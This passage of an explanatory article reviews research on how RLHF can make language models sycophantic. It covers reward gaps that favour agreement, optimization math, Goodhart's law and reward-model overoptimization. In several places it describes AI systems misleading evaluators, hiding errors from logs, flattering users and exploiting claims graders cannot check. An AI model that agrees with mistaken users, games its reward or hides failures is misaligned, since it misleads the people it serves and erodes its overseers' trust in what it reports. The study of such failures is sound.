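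Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. Many raters do lack that time, but they can still look up a paragraph, which this reward model couldn't do. The reading results show what happens when an evaluator has almost no way to check an answer. They roughly match what Lang's theory predicts, but they are only weak evidence of how badly ordinary RLHF misleads people.

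A control run in the original paper, in which Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, is more useful. Accuracy rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less. In the reading task, part of this result is to be expected, because the model was no longer rewarded for a convincing argument. In the programming task, however, the reward changed from using two simple tests to using all of them, so the evaluator saw more of the same kind of evidence. This supports the idea that a limited view causes errors that persuade evaluators. The result doesn't show whether a limited view also causes agreement with users, because nobody in these tasks had stated a view.

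### What better evaluation can and can't fix

One remedy is to train the reward model with an explicit model of what the rater can see. If a developer knows that a rater considers two explanations for a silent log equally likely, the developer can infer what she values from her choices. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters in four settings. Ordinary RLHF led to a wrong action in all four, and the corrected method led to the right one in three.

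The fourth failure illustrates a limit they proved. Even unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs may not be enough to work out what she values. In the software example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not error hiding was switched on, so her choices reveal only the average value of those two successes. A reward function could greatly overvalue the success with hiding switched on, undervalue the other enough to keep the average the same, and still predict the same choices. Optimizing it would teach the agent to hide errors.

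The evaluator's choices don't rule out a change to the values of sequences if the change averages to zero under her belief for every observation and some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce it. If no such change exists, her choices determine the values up to a constant, and small mistakes about her beliefs cause only small mistakes about her values.

A more basic obstacle in conversation is that this remedy assumes the training system has access to the states themselves. A developer can record a suppressed error message, but usually has no record of whether an answer about hives is true. The developer can know that the rater values truth without knowing which answers are true.

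Changing how raters choose doesn't always help either. Lang and colleagues give an abstract case that can be adapted to an assistant with three options: it can research an answer, invent one that looks just as good, or say it doesn't know. Research is best, but occasionally ends in "I don't know." If raters prefer answers to admissions of ignorance, inventing scores highest because it always produces an answer. If they prefer admissions, the assistant does best by never trying. If they rate the two equally, it has no reason to do the research. In this case, no way of choosing based on appearances alone teaches the assistant to do the research, so raters need to see more.

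*RLHS* (2025) proposes showing evaluators an answer's simulated consequences before they judge it. It includes a proof that the choices of a rater who follows the usual formula come arbitrarily close to fully informed ones as she sees further ahead. This should work for advice whose effects show up, such as a hive treatment that kills the bees. It won't help much with the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, because a user can believe that for a lifetime without anything going wrong.

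Developers can also pay experts to check some answers fully, but it matters a great deal which ones they check. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, tested this on trivia questions where the user had voiced a wrong belief. The assistant initially gave in 3.1% of the time, and optimizing it against an AI judge that favored agreement raised that to 37.7%. They then corrected the judge with true labels before optimizing. With 256 labels on the assistant's typical answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because nearly all of those answers were right and the labels rarely covered the judge's mistakes.

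Sampling answers that a model optimized against the judge might give, with extra weight on its less likely ones, reduced the error rate to 2.1% with the same number of labels. The judge was biased because its prompt instructed it to reward agreement, and the correction replaced its scores with the truth, so real raters and reward models will be harder to correct. Still, the result suggests that a developer who checks a random sample of ordinary answers could miss almost all of the bias.

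### Evidence against a strong prior belief

On this account, more evidence should correct raters' mistakes, even when they start out with strong beliefs. Suppose a rater is 90% sure that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, which is odds of 9 to 1. She then sees two independent sources, each five times as likely to exist if the belief is false. The first lowers her odds to 9 to 5, so she still thinks the belief is probably true. Because her prior was so strong, she needs the second source to change her mind, which lowers her odds to 9 to 25, or a 26% chance that the belief is true.

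A rater who judges only by whether an answer matches her beliefs would prefer the agreeing answer about as often as before, whatever evidence she saw. Many people probably fall somewhere between her and a rater who always follows the evidence. If looking up the Great Wall would change the contractor's mind, her problem is as much a lack of information as her existing belief.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. Participants answered questions about unfamiliar science and technology, and about half started from a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. After reading a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one answer, participants were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. After talking to a single AI adviser that argued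 for whichever answer it had been assigned, they were no more accurate (48.8%, compared with 51.3% before).

In the debate group, 58.7% of participants started out wrong and accuracy rose by 16.3 percentage points, so at least a quarter of those who were wrong must have switched to the right answer. Evidence from both sides can therefore correct mistaken evaluators, although some may have started with a guess rather than a firm belief. More than four in ten participants were still wrong afterwards.

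AI judges, which now supply many preference labels, did less well. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after it read the debate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same kind of instruction, improved from 4% to 20%. Claude's drop in accuracy after seeing both sides suggests that it favored the answer matching its belief, more than that it lacked evidence, although it had been instructed to hold that belief.

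A direct test would collect preference labels from raters who share a user's false belief, after giving a random half of them good sources and time to read them. Every rater would compare an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. If the preference for agreement disappeared among raters who had the sources, missing evidence would explain it. If it persisted, the raters would be holding on to the belief or rewarding agreement for some other reason. Better labels would still have to reach the assistant through a reward model, and Chandna and colleagues' rerun suggests that this works only if the reward model also has access to the relevant evidence.

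## How optimization enlarges a small bias toward agreement

Mistaken beliefs, supportiveness and hidden truth can each give a reward model a slight preference for agreement. In the Great Wall example with independent raters, the raters preferred the agreeing response 56% of the time, and its reward was only 0.24 higher than that of the correcting response. An assistant trained on that reward may agree a little more often than before or almost always, depending on how hard the developer optimizes, so its rate of agreement won't simply match the raters' 56%. Shapira and colleagues calculate how optimization changes the model's responses when the reward is held fixed.

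### Reweighting the starting model

The exact solution to the RLHF objective is the model that training would produce if it could adjust the probability of every response separately and continued until no improvement was left to make:

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)}}{Z_k(x)}, \qquad Z_k(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{k\,r(x,y)}\big]$$

Here $k = 1/\beta$ is the optimization strength. Training multiplies each response's starting probability by a weight, $e^{kr}$, then divides by the average weight, $Z_k$, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If one response earns one more point of reward than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7 at strength 1 and about 55 at strength 4. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $k$, so strengths are comparable only between reward models that use the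 same scale.

Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if a response agrees with the user's stance and 0 if it corrects it. Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy as the average of $A$ on prompts where the stance is false. Their first theorem gives the change on any one prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\, e^{k r}\big)}{Z_k}$$

The covariance is positive when the starting model's agreeing responses tend to have above-average weights. Optimization makes agreement more common only in that case.

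Since a response here either agrees or corrects, the covariance splits into simpler parts. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's responses that agree, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses. The change is then

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z_k}$$

The difference $m_1 - m_0$ sets the direction in which the model moves. The factor $p(1-p)$ limits how far it can move, because optimization can only select among responses that the starting model already gives. This factor is largest when the model agrees half the time, and zero when it always or never agrees.

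To put numbers on this, suppose that all agreeing responses earn the same reward and all correcting responses earn the same lower one, with a gap of $\Delta$ between them. The formula then reduces to a rule about odds:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1 - p_{\text{after}}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times e^{k\Delta}$$

If a model starts by agreeing with 30% of mistaken users, the odds of agreement are 3 to 7. At strength 1, the gap of 0.24 multiplies those odds by about 1.27, which raises the agreement rate to 35%. If the users themselves label the responses, the gap is 1.39, which multiplies the original odds by 4 and raises the rate to 63%.

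| Starting agreement rate | Reward gap | After optimization at strength 1 | After optimization at strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.24 (independent raters) | 35% | 53% |
| 30% | 1.39 (users label their own prompts) | 63% | 99% |
| 1% | 0.24 | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 1.39 | 3.9% | 72% |

A model that starts out agreeing half the time ends up agreeing 56% of the time at strength 1, exactly as often as the raters preferred agreement. With the same labels, it agrees 72% of the time at strength 4 and about 92% at strength 10.

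The bottom rows of the table show a case where the model is confident in its answer and starts out agreeing with only 1% of mistaken users. The larger gap raises that rate by just three percentage points at strength 1, but to 72% at strength 4. Shapira and colleagues' conclusion that a model confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user's stance, largely escapes amplification therefore holds under weak pressure but not at strength 4.

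### Weak and strong pressure

When $k$ is small, $e^{kr}$ is close to $1 + kr$, and the change in agreement is approximately

$$k\,p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is now the gap between average rewards. For the 30% model with a gap of 0.24, this predicts a rise of 5.0 points at strength 1, and the exact figure is 5.3. For a gap of 1.39 at strength 4 it predicts an agreement rate of 146%, so the approximation is useful only for weak optimization. There it gives a simple test: the assistant becomes more sycophantic on a prompt if agreeing responses earn more on average.

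Strong optimization can increase agreement even when weak optimization reduces it, because exponential weights favor the very highest rewards. Suppose every correcting response earns 1 point, while 95% of agreeing responses earn nothing and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, earn 3. Corrections earn far more on average, and at strength 1 the agreement rate falls from 30% to 24%. But at strength 2 the charming responses gain enough weight to raise the rate to 55%, and at strength 4 it passes 98%. A developer who checked the average reward or tried a short training run would have expected optimization to reduce sycophancy.

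The reverse can also happen. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreement earns a higher reward on average, but a few corrections with very high rewards dominate as optimization gets stronger. The rewards they measured on real responses were also skewed to different degrees for agreement and correction, so the average gap does not always reliably predict the effect of strong optimization.

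### Choosing the best of N

Best-of-N selection follows a similar law, with ranks in place of exponential weights. Let $U_x(y)$ be the share of the starting model's responses to a prompt that score no higher than $y$. A response wins if all $N-1$ of the other draws score lower, which happens with probability $U_x(y)^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ draws could be the winner, so the change in agreement is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\; U_x(y)^{N-1}\big)$$

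This equation holds exactly (ties aside), whereas the formula for RLHF assumes that training has reached its optimum.

Since only the ranking matters, a tiny but consistent advantage can have a large effect. If every agreeing response scores even slightly higher than every correcting one, the assistant corrects the user only when all N draws are corrections. If 30% of draws agree with the user, the selected response agrees 51% of the time with two draws, 76% with four and 99.7% with sixteen. The effect is smaller with real rewards, because some corrections outscore some agreeing responses. If a randomly chosen agreeing response outscores a randomly chosen correction 56% of the time, two draws raise agreement only to about 33%.

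### From labels to the reward gap

The reward gap itself comes from the labels, and specifically from mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects. In symbols, the average log-odds that Shapira and colleagues use to measure rater bias are

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_1$ is a random agreeing response and $y_0$ a random correcting one. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, labels are unlimited and the reward model can fit any set of scores, $B$ is exactly equal to the reward gap.

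$B$ can be negative even when agreement wins most mixed pairs. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses are ordinary and beat any correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so badly argued that raters choose it only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. The ordinary responses have log-odds of +0.41 and the bad one has −4.60, so the average is −0.09. Log-odds, unlike win rates, have no lower limit, so a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any win rate below 100%.

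But the negative gap would give users little protection, because even mild optimization discards the badly argued responses, and the ordinary agreeing ones then do better than the corrections. In this example, agreement declines only at strengths below about 0.1, and at strength 1 it rises from 30% to 37%. Whenever the corrections all earn the same reward and raters prefer agreement in most mixed pairs, any strength of 1 or more increases agreement.

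Raters' choices may also not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. If they choose response A over C 41% of the time, and C over D 6% of the time, the formula implies that they choose A over D about 4% of the time. In a counterexample that Shapira and colleagues constructed, they do so 13% of the time. The reward model can't fit all of these choices exactly, and it ends up with a gap of −0.07 even though the raters' bias is +0.32.

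A further theorem limits how much damage this kind of error can do. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average error, over mixed pairs, in predicting how often raters choose the agreeing response. If all the true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, then

$$\Delta \;\geq\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

For probabilities between 10% and 90%, a bias of 1.39 guarantees a positive gap as long as the reward model's predictions are off by less than 12 percentage points on average. With a bias of 0.24, the average error must be about 2 points or less for the guarantee to hold. The theory therefore gives firm predictions when raters strongly favor agreement. If they favor it only slightly, ordinary error in the reward model could cancel the bias or add to it.

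### Measuring the gap in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues looked for these gaps in three openly available reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. They took factual questions from the test set that Sharma's team built. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested an answer, and in others the user objected to an answer the assistant had already given. In one prompt, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and said they thought it could.

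For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 responses under an instruction to support the user's stance and never correct it, and 64 under an instruction to put factual accuracy first. The agreeing responses received a higher average reward than the correcting ones on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user objected to an earlier answer. The largest reward model did no better than the smallest.

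These reward models therefore favored correction on most prompts. If they are typical, optimization should make an assistant more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others, a pattern that a general bias toward agreement would not produce.

The agreeing set may also have scored higher on some prompts because of its style. A response written under instructions never to doubt the user is likely to sound warmer and more certain. Shapira and colleagues point this out but did not control for length or tone. In one of their prompt templates, the user also suggests the correct answer. If the 30 to 40% includes those prompts, some of the positive gaps come from rewarding correct answers.

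Next they tested whether the sign of the gap predicts how optimization changes sycophancy. They divided the prompts into those where agreement had scored higher and those where correction had, then applied best-of-N to a version of Llama 3 trained with supervised fine-tuning. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on the prompts with positive gaps and less sycophantic on those with negative gaps.

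Part of this result is mathematically unavoidable, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the winners. The prediction could still have failed in two ways. The gap was measured on responses that one model had been instructed to write, while best-of-N chose from another model's responses, so the gap might not have carried over. A few extreme rewards might also have reversed the direction, as in the example of the charming responses. Neither problem was large enough to make the prediction fail.

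Shapira and colleagues' evidence on training is more limited. A version of the same Llama model that had also gone through reinforcement learning was more sycophantic across all the prompts than the fine-tuned version. Most of those prompts had negative gaps, so the sign test alone doesn't predict an overall rise. Sycophancy may have risen more on the prompts with positive gaps than it fell on the others, or the reward used to train this model may have favored agreement more than the three rewards they measured.

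The theory also leaves out another possible reason, because it treats each prompt separately, as if training on one question had no effect on the answers to others. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning to agree where agreement is rewarded could make it agree more where it isn't. The other idealizations, unlimited labels and training that reaches the exact optimum, also fail in practice, but this one bears most directly on sycophancy, because people usually use the word for a habit that spreads from prompt to prompt.

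### Subtracting the gap

If the reward gap causes the increase, removing the gap should stop it. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest change to the reward that would do this, which is to subtract a fixed penalty from agreeing responses on prompts where the user is wrong:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the simple example, the penalty equals the gap, 0.24 or 1.39, and the agreement rate stays at 30% however strong the optimization is. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities among responses that agree with the user, or among those that correct the user, so the assistant still learns to prefer clear answers to muddled ones. Of all the models that agree with mistaken users no more than the starting model does, the penalty produces the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result.

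Training two copies of a model, one with the penalty and one without, would be a sharper experiment than sorting prompts by sign. If sycophancy rose equally in both, the reward gap on those prompts could not be the main cause. Shapira and colleagues haven't run this comparison, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that best-of-N then chose less sycophantic responses.

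To use the penalty, the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, including implied agreement, and has to know which users are wrong, or the assistant will also learn to contradict users who are right. The penalty also only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a starting model that already gives in to 30% of mistaken users will continue to do so.

### When only correct answers earn a reward

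Optimization can enlarge agreement even if nobody prefers it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a covariance law for a single step of training and recognize it as the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For a trait that can be read off the response itself, such as agreement, the change in its average over one step is

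$$\mathrm{Cov}(\omega, A)$$

where $\omega$ is the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. Putting the exact RLHF solution in for the new probabilities gives $\omega = e^{kr}/Z_k$ and recovers the theorem of Shapira and colleagues. The Price version doesn't assume that training reaches any optimum. It also makes no reference to why a response gained probability, so a trait can spread simply because it often accompanies whatever earns the reward.

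To test this, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on four-option arithmetic questions and rewarded only correct answers. Except in a control run, each prompt included a hint, such as a user's guess, that was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time, depending on the run. They then measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint named it than when the hint named a different wrong option. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

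After 100 updates, the models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Those trained with 10% or 25% accurate hints, or with none, showed almost no change. In every condition, the sum of the covariances over the run matched the measured change to within 0.033 on average.

With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, but one that is right half the time is worth following if the model can't do the sum. These models had at most 16 tokens for a response, which left no room to work through the problem. Copying the hint was probably a good strategy during training, and it became sycophantic when the hints were always wrong. Similarly, a reward for accuracy could teach an assistant to defer to its users if they are usually right and it can't easily check, so approval is only one of several rewards that can encourage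 agreement.

The covariances closely match the behavior, which shows that the accounting works, but it isn't a forecast because calculating $\omega$ requires the updated model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) extends this kind of analysis with a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### A learner that can't separate honesty from agreement

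In Shapira and colleagues' theory, a reward that favors correction at every optimization strength reduces sycophancy. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that can stay sycophantic even when honesty earns more approval, because it misinterprets its feedback.

Their learner has two options when a user is wrong: agree, or answer honestly. Evaluators approve of agreement with probability $p_S$ and of honesty with probability $p_H$. The learner can't represent these as separate facts. It has a single number, $\theta$, which it takes to be the approval rate for agreement, and it assumes that the rate for honesty must be $1-\theta$. If it agrees a share $s$ of the time, the value of $\theta$ that best fits its experience is

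$$\theta^* = s\,p_S + (1-s)(1-p_H)$$

It then chooses agreement if $\theta^*$ is above one half, and honesty if it is below.

Suppose evaluators approve of honest answers 80% of the time and agreeing ones 60% of the time. A learner that always agrees gets 60% approval, estimates that honesty would get only 40%, and keeps agreeing. A learner that is always honest gets 80% approval, estimates that agreement would get 20%, and stays honest. With these rates, a learner that agrees more than 75% of the time will settle into agreement, and one that agrees less often will settle into honesty.

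| Approval rates | Learner with one number | Learner that tracks both rates |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement above 50%, honesty below | Agrees | Agrees |
| Honesty above 50%, agreement below | Is honest | Is honest |
| Both above 50% | Settles into either, depending on where it starts | Chooses whichever earns more |
| Both below 50% | Switches back and forth | Chooses whichever earns more |

This learner is guaranteed to be honest only if evaluators approve of honest answers more than half the time and of agreeing answers less than half the time. Approving of honest answers more often than agreeing ones isn't enough.

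The two theories therefore disagree about the effect of the starting point. For Shapira and colleagues, it affects how far the model moves but not the direction. A model that agrees 99% of the time, with a reward gap of −0.24, would still improve at strength 1, though only to 98.7%, while the learner in *Epistemic Traps* would not improve. The difference comes from a strong assumption in *Epistemic Traps*, that the learner forms a belief about what evaluators approve of and acts on it. RLHF doesn't require such a belief, so a few honest answers that score higher are enough to start the improvement.

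Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on six language models, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and small versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, without training any of them. Each model chose between agreeing and being honest 50 times in a row, with its last ten choices and their outcomes in the prompt, while the experimenters varied the approval rate for each choice. The models were reliably honest when evaluators mostly approved of honesty and mostly disapproved of agreement. Results varied widely from run to run when both approval rates were high, and the models switched between the two choices most often when both rates were low.

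That pattern fits the theory, but it would also fit a much simpler habit of repeating whatever recently won approval and trying the alternative after a run of disapproval. A model with that habit would often stick with its first choice when both options usually win approval, and would keep switching when neither does, even if it didn't confuse honesty with disagreement. The experiment changed only the prompt, so it also doesn't show whether training on approval would produce the same trap.

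The trap also depends on how developers collect approval. When a rater compares an agreeing response with a correcting one, a win for either is a loss for the other, so the two approval rates add up to 100%. The learner's assumption is then correct, and the learner chooses whichever response raters prefer. Both rates can exceed 50% only if people rate responses one at a time, as users do when they give a thumbs-up. If language models learn in the way Xu and colleagues suppose, models trained on individual ratings are more vulnerable to the trap than models trained on comparisons.

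## Approval as a measure that fails when pushed too far

Approval is a fair guide to the quality of ordinary responses. Raters usually prefer a clear, correct answer to a muddled one, so an assistant that starts to win more approval is probably improving. When training optimizes harder for approval, however, the reward can keep rising while the answers get worse.

Goodhart's law is the general name for this problem. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The usual version today is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Here the measure is approval, and sycophancy is one thing that can grow when approval no longer tracks quality.

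### Four ways the measure can fail

Goodhart's law doesn't explain why the regularity collapses. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from plain error. Write a response's reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is its true quality and $X$ is the error, both measured from their averages. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed, a response with reward $u$ has an expected quality of

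$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

If quality and error vary equally, then on average half of a response's lead in reward comes from higher quality and half from error. Suppose the error includes the pleasure raters take in agreement. The highest-scoring of a hundred responses will then tend to be better than average, but also more agreeable than its quality warrants. Quality still rises with reward, but more slowly than the scores suggest.

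Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a measure to values where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among the responses that raters compared, the warmer ones may also have been more attentive, so the reward model learned to score warmth highly. Training then produces responses warmer than any in the data, such as one that calls a dull business plan a work of genius, and warmth that extreme no longer indicates attentiveness.

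In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated for a reason that optimizing the measure doesn't change. If users are right 80% of the time, as the beekeepers were, good answers will mostly agree with them, and a reward model can learn that agreement is a sign of quality. Training the assistant to agree more often doesn't make users right more often.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with its own goals. For example, an assistant that wanted approval could work out which claims its graders could not check and use those claims to flatter them.

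### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far an assistant can be optimized against a reward model before quality declines. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimized an assistant against each one, and scored the results with the gold model.

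They measured optimization by the distance $d$ from the starting model, which is the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in true quality, $R$, followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ reflects the early gains, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly they wear off. Each method has its own values for both. For best-of-N, the divergence depends only on the number of draws, $N$, and equals $\ln N - (N-1)/N$.

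If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-N, values chosen for easy arithmetic, the slope of the curve, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, reaches zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$. The gain peaks there at $\alpha^2/4\beta = 1$ and falls back to zero at $d = 4$.

| Draws (N) | Distance from starting model | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
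| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Four draws capture almost two-thirds of the possible gain, and a developer who stopped anywhere between 16 and 1,000 would lose little. On the reinforcement learning curve the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and quality returns to its starting level about 2.7 times as far out. (The formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinite slope.)

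Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using at most 1,000 draws. When they then ran 60,000, the formula predicted the result well. The simple regressional error described above would never make quality fall, so they attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart.

More labels and larger reward models both raised quality and reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, the reward models were barely better than chance. In these experiments, the KL penalty did no better than stopping training early. Collecting fresh labels during training should help more. If the developer retrains the reward model so that training covers the same distance in $k$ equal rounds, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \ln k$. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that such retraining slows the decline but that each round brings less improvement.

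*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for response length, a well-known source of false reward, did not remove the decline in quality.

However, a model's distance from its starting point is a poor guide to when the decline will start. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports experiments on open Pythia models trained without a penalty tying them to the starting model. At similar divergences, the model with 2.8 billion parameters was severely overoptimized, but those with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not immediately collapse. A developer therefore can't find the safe distance on one model and apply it to another.

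Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 labels. They derived and tested a rule for how the best achievable gain depends on the number of labels, $M$, and the allowed divergence, $K$:

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

Once $K$ passes roughly $\ln M$, the labels can't support any more optimization, and optimizing further risks making the answers worse. The returns from adding labels also diminish very quickly. Where labels are the limit, doubling the gain requires raising their number to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The predicted dependence on labels fit the data closely, although a plain logarithm fit nearly as well in several settings.

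These curves describe overall quality. An assistant past its peak might be flattering, long-winded or vague, so the curves predict more sycophancy only if the reward model overvalues agreement.

### When flattery occasionally earns an enormous score

Average quality can also stall because of very rare responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are an example, with occasional days far outside the normal range.

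Suppose ordinary responses score about 0, but one in a million is flattery so effective that it scores 100. An assistant that gave such flattery 1% of the time would gain one point of average reward at a KL divergence of about 0.08. If one response in a trillion scored 10,000, giving it once in 10,000 replies would produce the same gain at a divergence below 0.002. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 0.5.

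Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. If true quality is light-tailed, the average quality of such a model is no better than the starting model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

An assistant that failed like this would answer nearly every prompt as before and flatter extravagantly on a few. The developer would see a high reward and a tiny divergence, which normally suggests that training has gone well. A check of several hundred replies would probably miss flattery that appeared once in 10,000.

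Capping the divergence might not help. Kwa and colleagues argue that the assistant could then gain more reward by making its rare flattery more extreme, and could offset the extra divergence by letting the quality of its other answers fall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found a still worse pattern, in which higher scores go with lower quality among the top-scoring responses. This happens when errors follow a power law and have a heavier tail than quality does.

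There is little evidence so far that reward models have such tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for text that would earn unusually high rewards. Using the best text they found 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13 and raised the reward by less than 0.03 points. A stronger search, or a test of a newer reward model, might still find extreme scores. The theorem also shows only that harmful models exist, and ordinary training may never reach them.

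If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty keeps improving the answers, with no peak. Gao and colleagues' curves did peak, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because error depends on quality.

A reward model can also mislead when its errors depend on the quality of the answer. If it scores excellent and terrible answers accurately but middling ones erratically, the very highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers that it overrated. Charming but unremarkable replies could benefit in this way even if its errors are not heavy-tailed.

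### A misread target or a wrong one

One prompt in Gao and colleagues' experiment was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 sampled answers, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100, the small model scored a sentence about a tornado highest, but the gold model gave it −0.34, so the small model had failed to match the standard it was trained to imitate.

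With 30,000 draws, the selected answer was about potholes. This time the gold model also scored the selected answer higher than the sponge answer, at 0.55. A perfect copy of the gold model would have made the same mistake, because the error was in the gold model's own scoring.

Sycophancy could arise because the reward model scores agreement more highly than its raters do, or because the raters prefer agreement and the model represents that preference accurately. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment covers only the mismatch between the reward model and the labels, not any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

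In the Great Wall example, the assistant initially agreed with 30% of mistaken users. Training on the independent raters' reward gap of 0.24 at optimization strength 4 raised this to 53%. If a reward model trained on too few labels overestimated the gap as 1, the assistant would agree with 96%. More labels would correct the estimate and bring agreement back down to 53%, but no number of labels from the same raters would bring it back to 30%. If the raters had preferred correction, training on an accurate estimate of their preference would have reduced agreement below 30%.

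| Change | If the reward model overstates raters' taste for agreement | If raters really prefer agreement |
|---|---|---|
| More labels from the same population | Less sycophancy | The preference remains |
| A larger, more accurate reward model | Less sycophancy | A more faithful copy of the preference |
| A different target, such as verified correctness | Less sycophancy, if the new target is sound | Less sycophancy, if the new target is sound |

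Sharma and colleagues suggest pooling the judgments of more people, which removes random mistakes but not a bias the raters share. In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the gain still grew with more data in much the same way even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. Sharma and colleagues also suggest helping raters make their judgments, which could change what they prefer and therefore the target itself.

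The most direct evidence compares reward models with people on the same responses. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. For each question, they made two versions of a response, which differed mainly in how much they flattered and agreed with the user. People chose the more sycophantic version about half the time. Four reward models trained on a widely used preference dataset scored that version higher at a similar or slightly lower rate.

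These reward models therefore did not exaggerate people's taste for flattery overall, though they did overrate vague and jargon-filled answers. They still disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of individual pairs. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models to penalize sycophancy, disagreement rose to 44%, because they already penalized it slightly more than the raters did. The same kind of training brought the models closer to people on vagueness, as expected if they had originally misjudged people's preferences.

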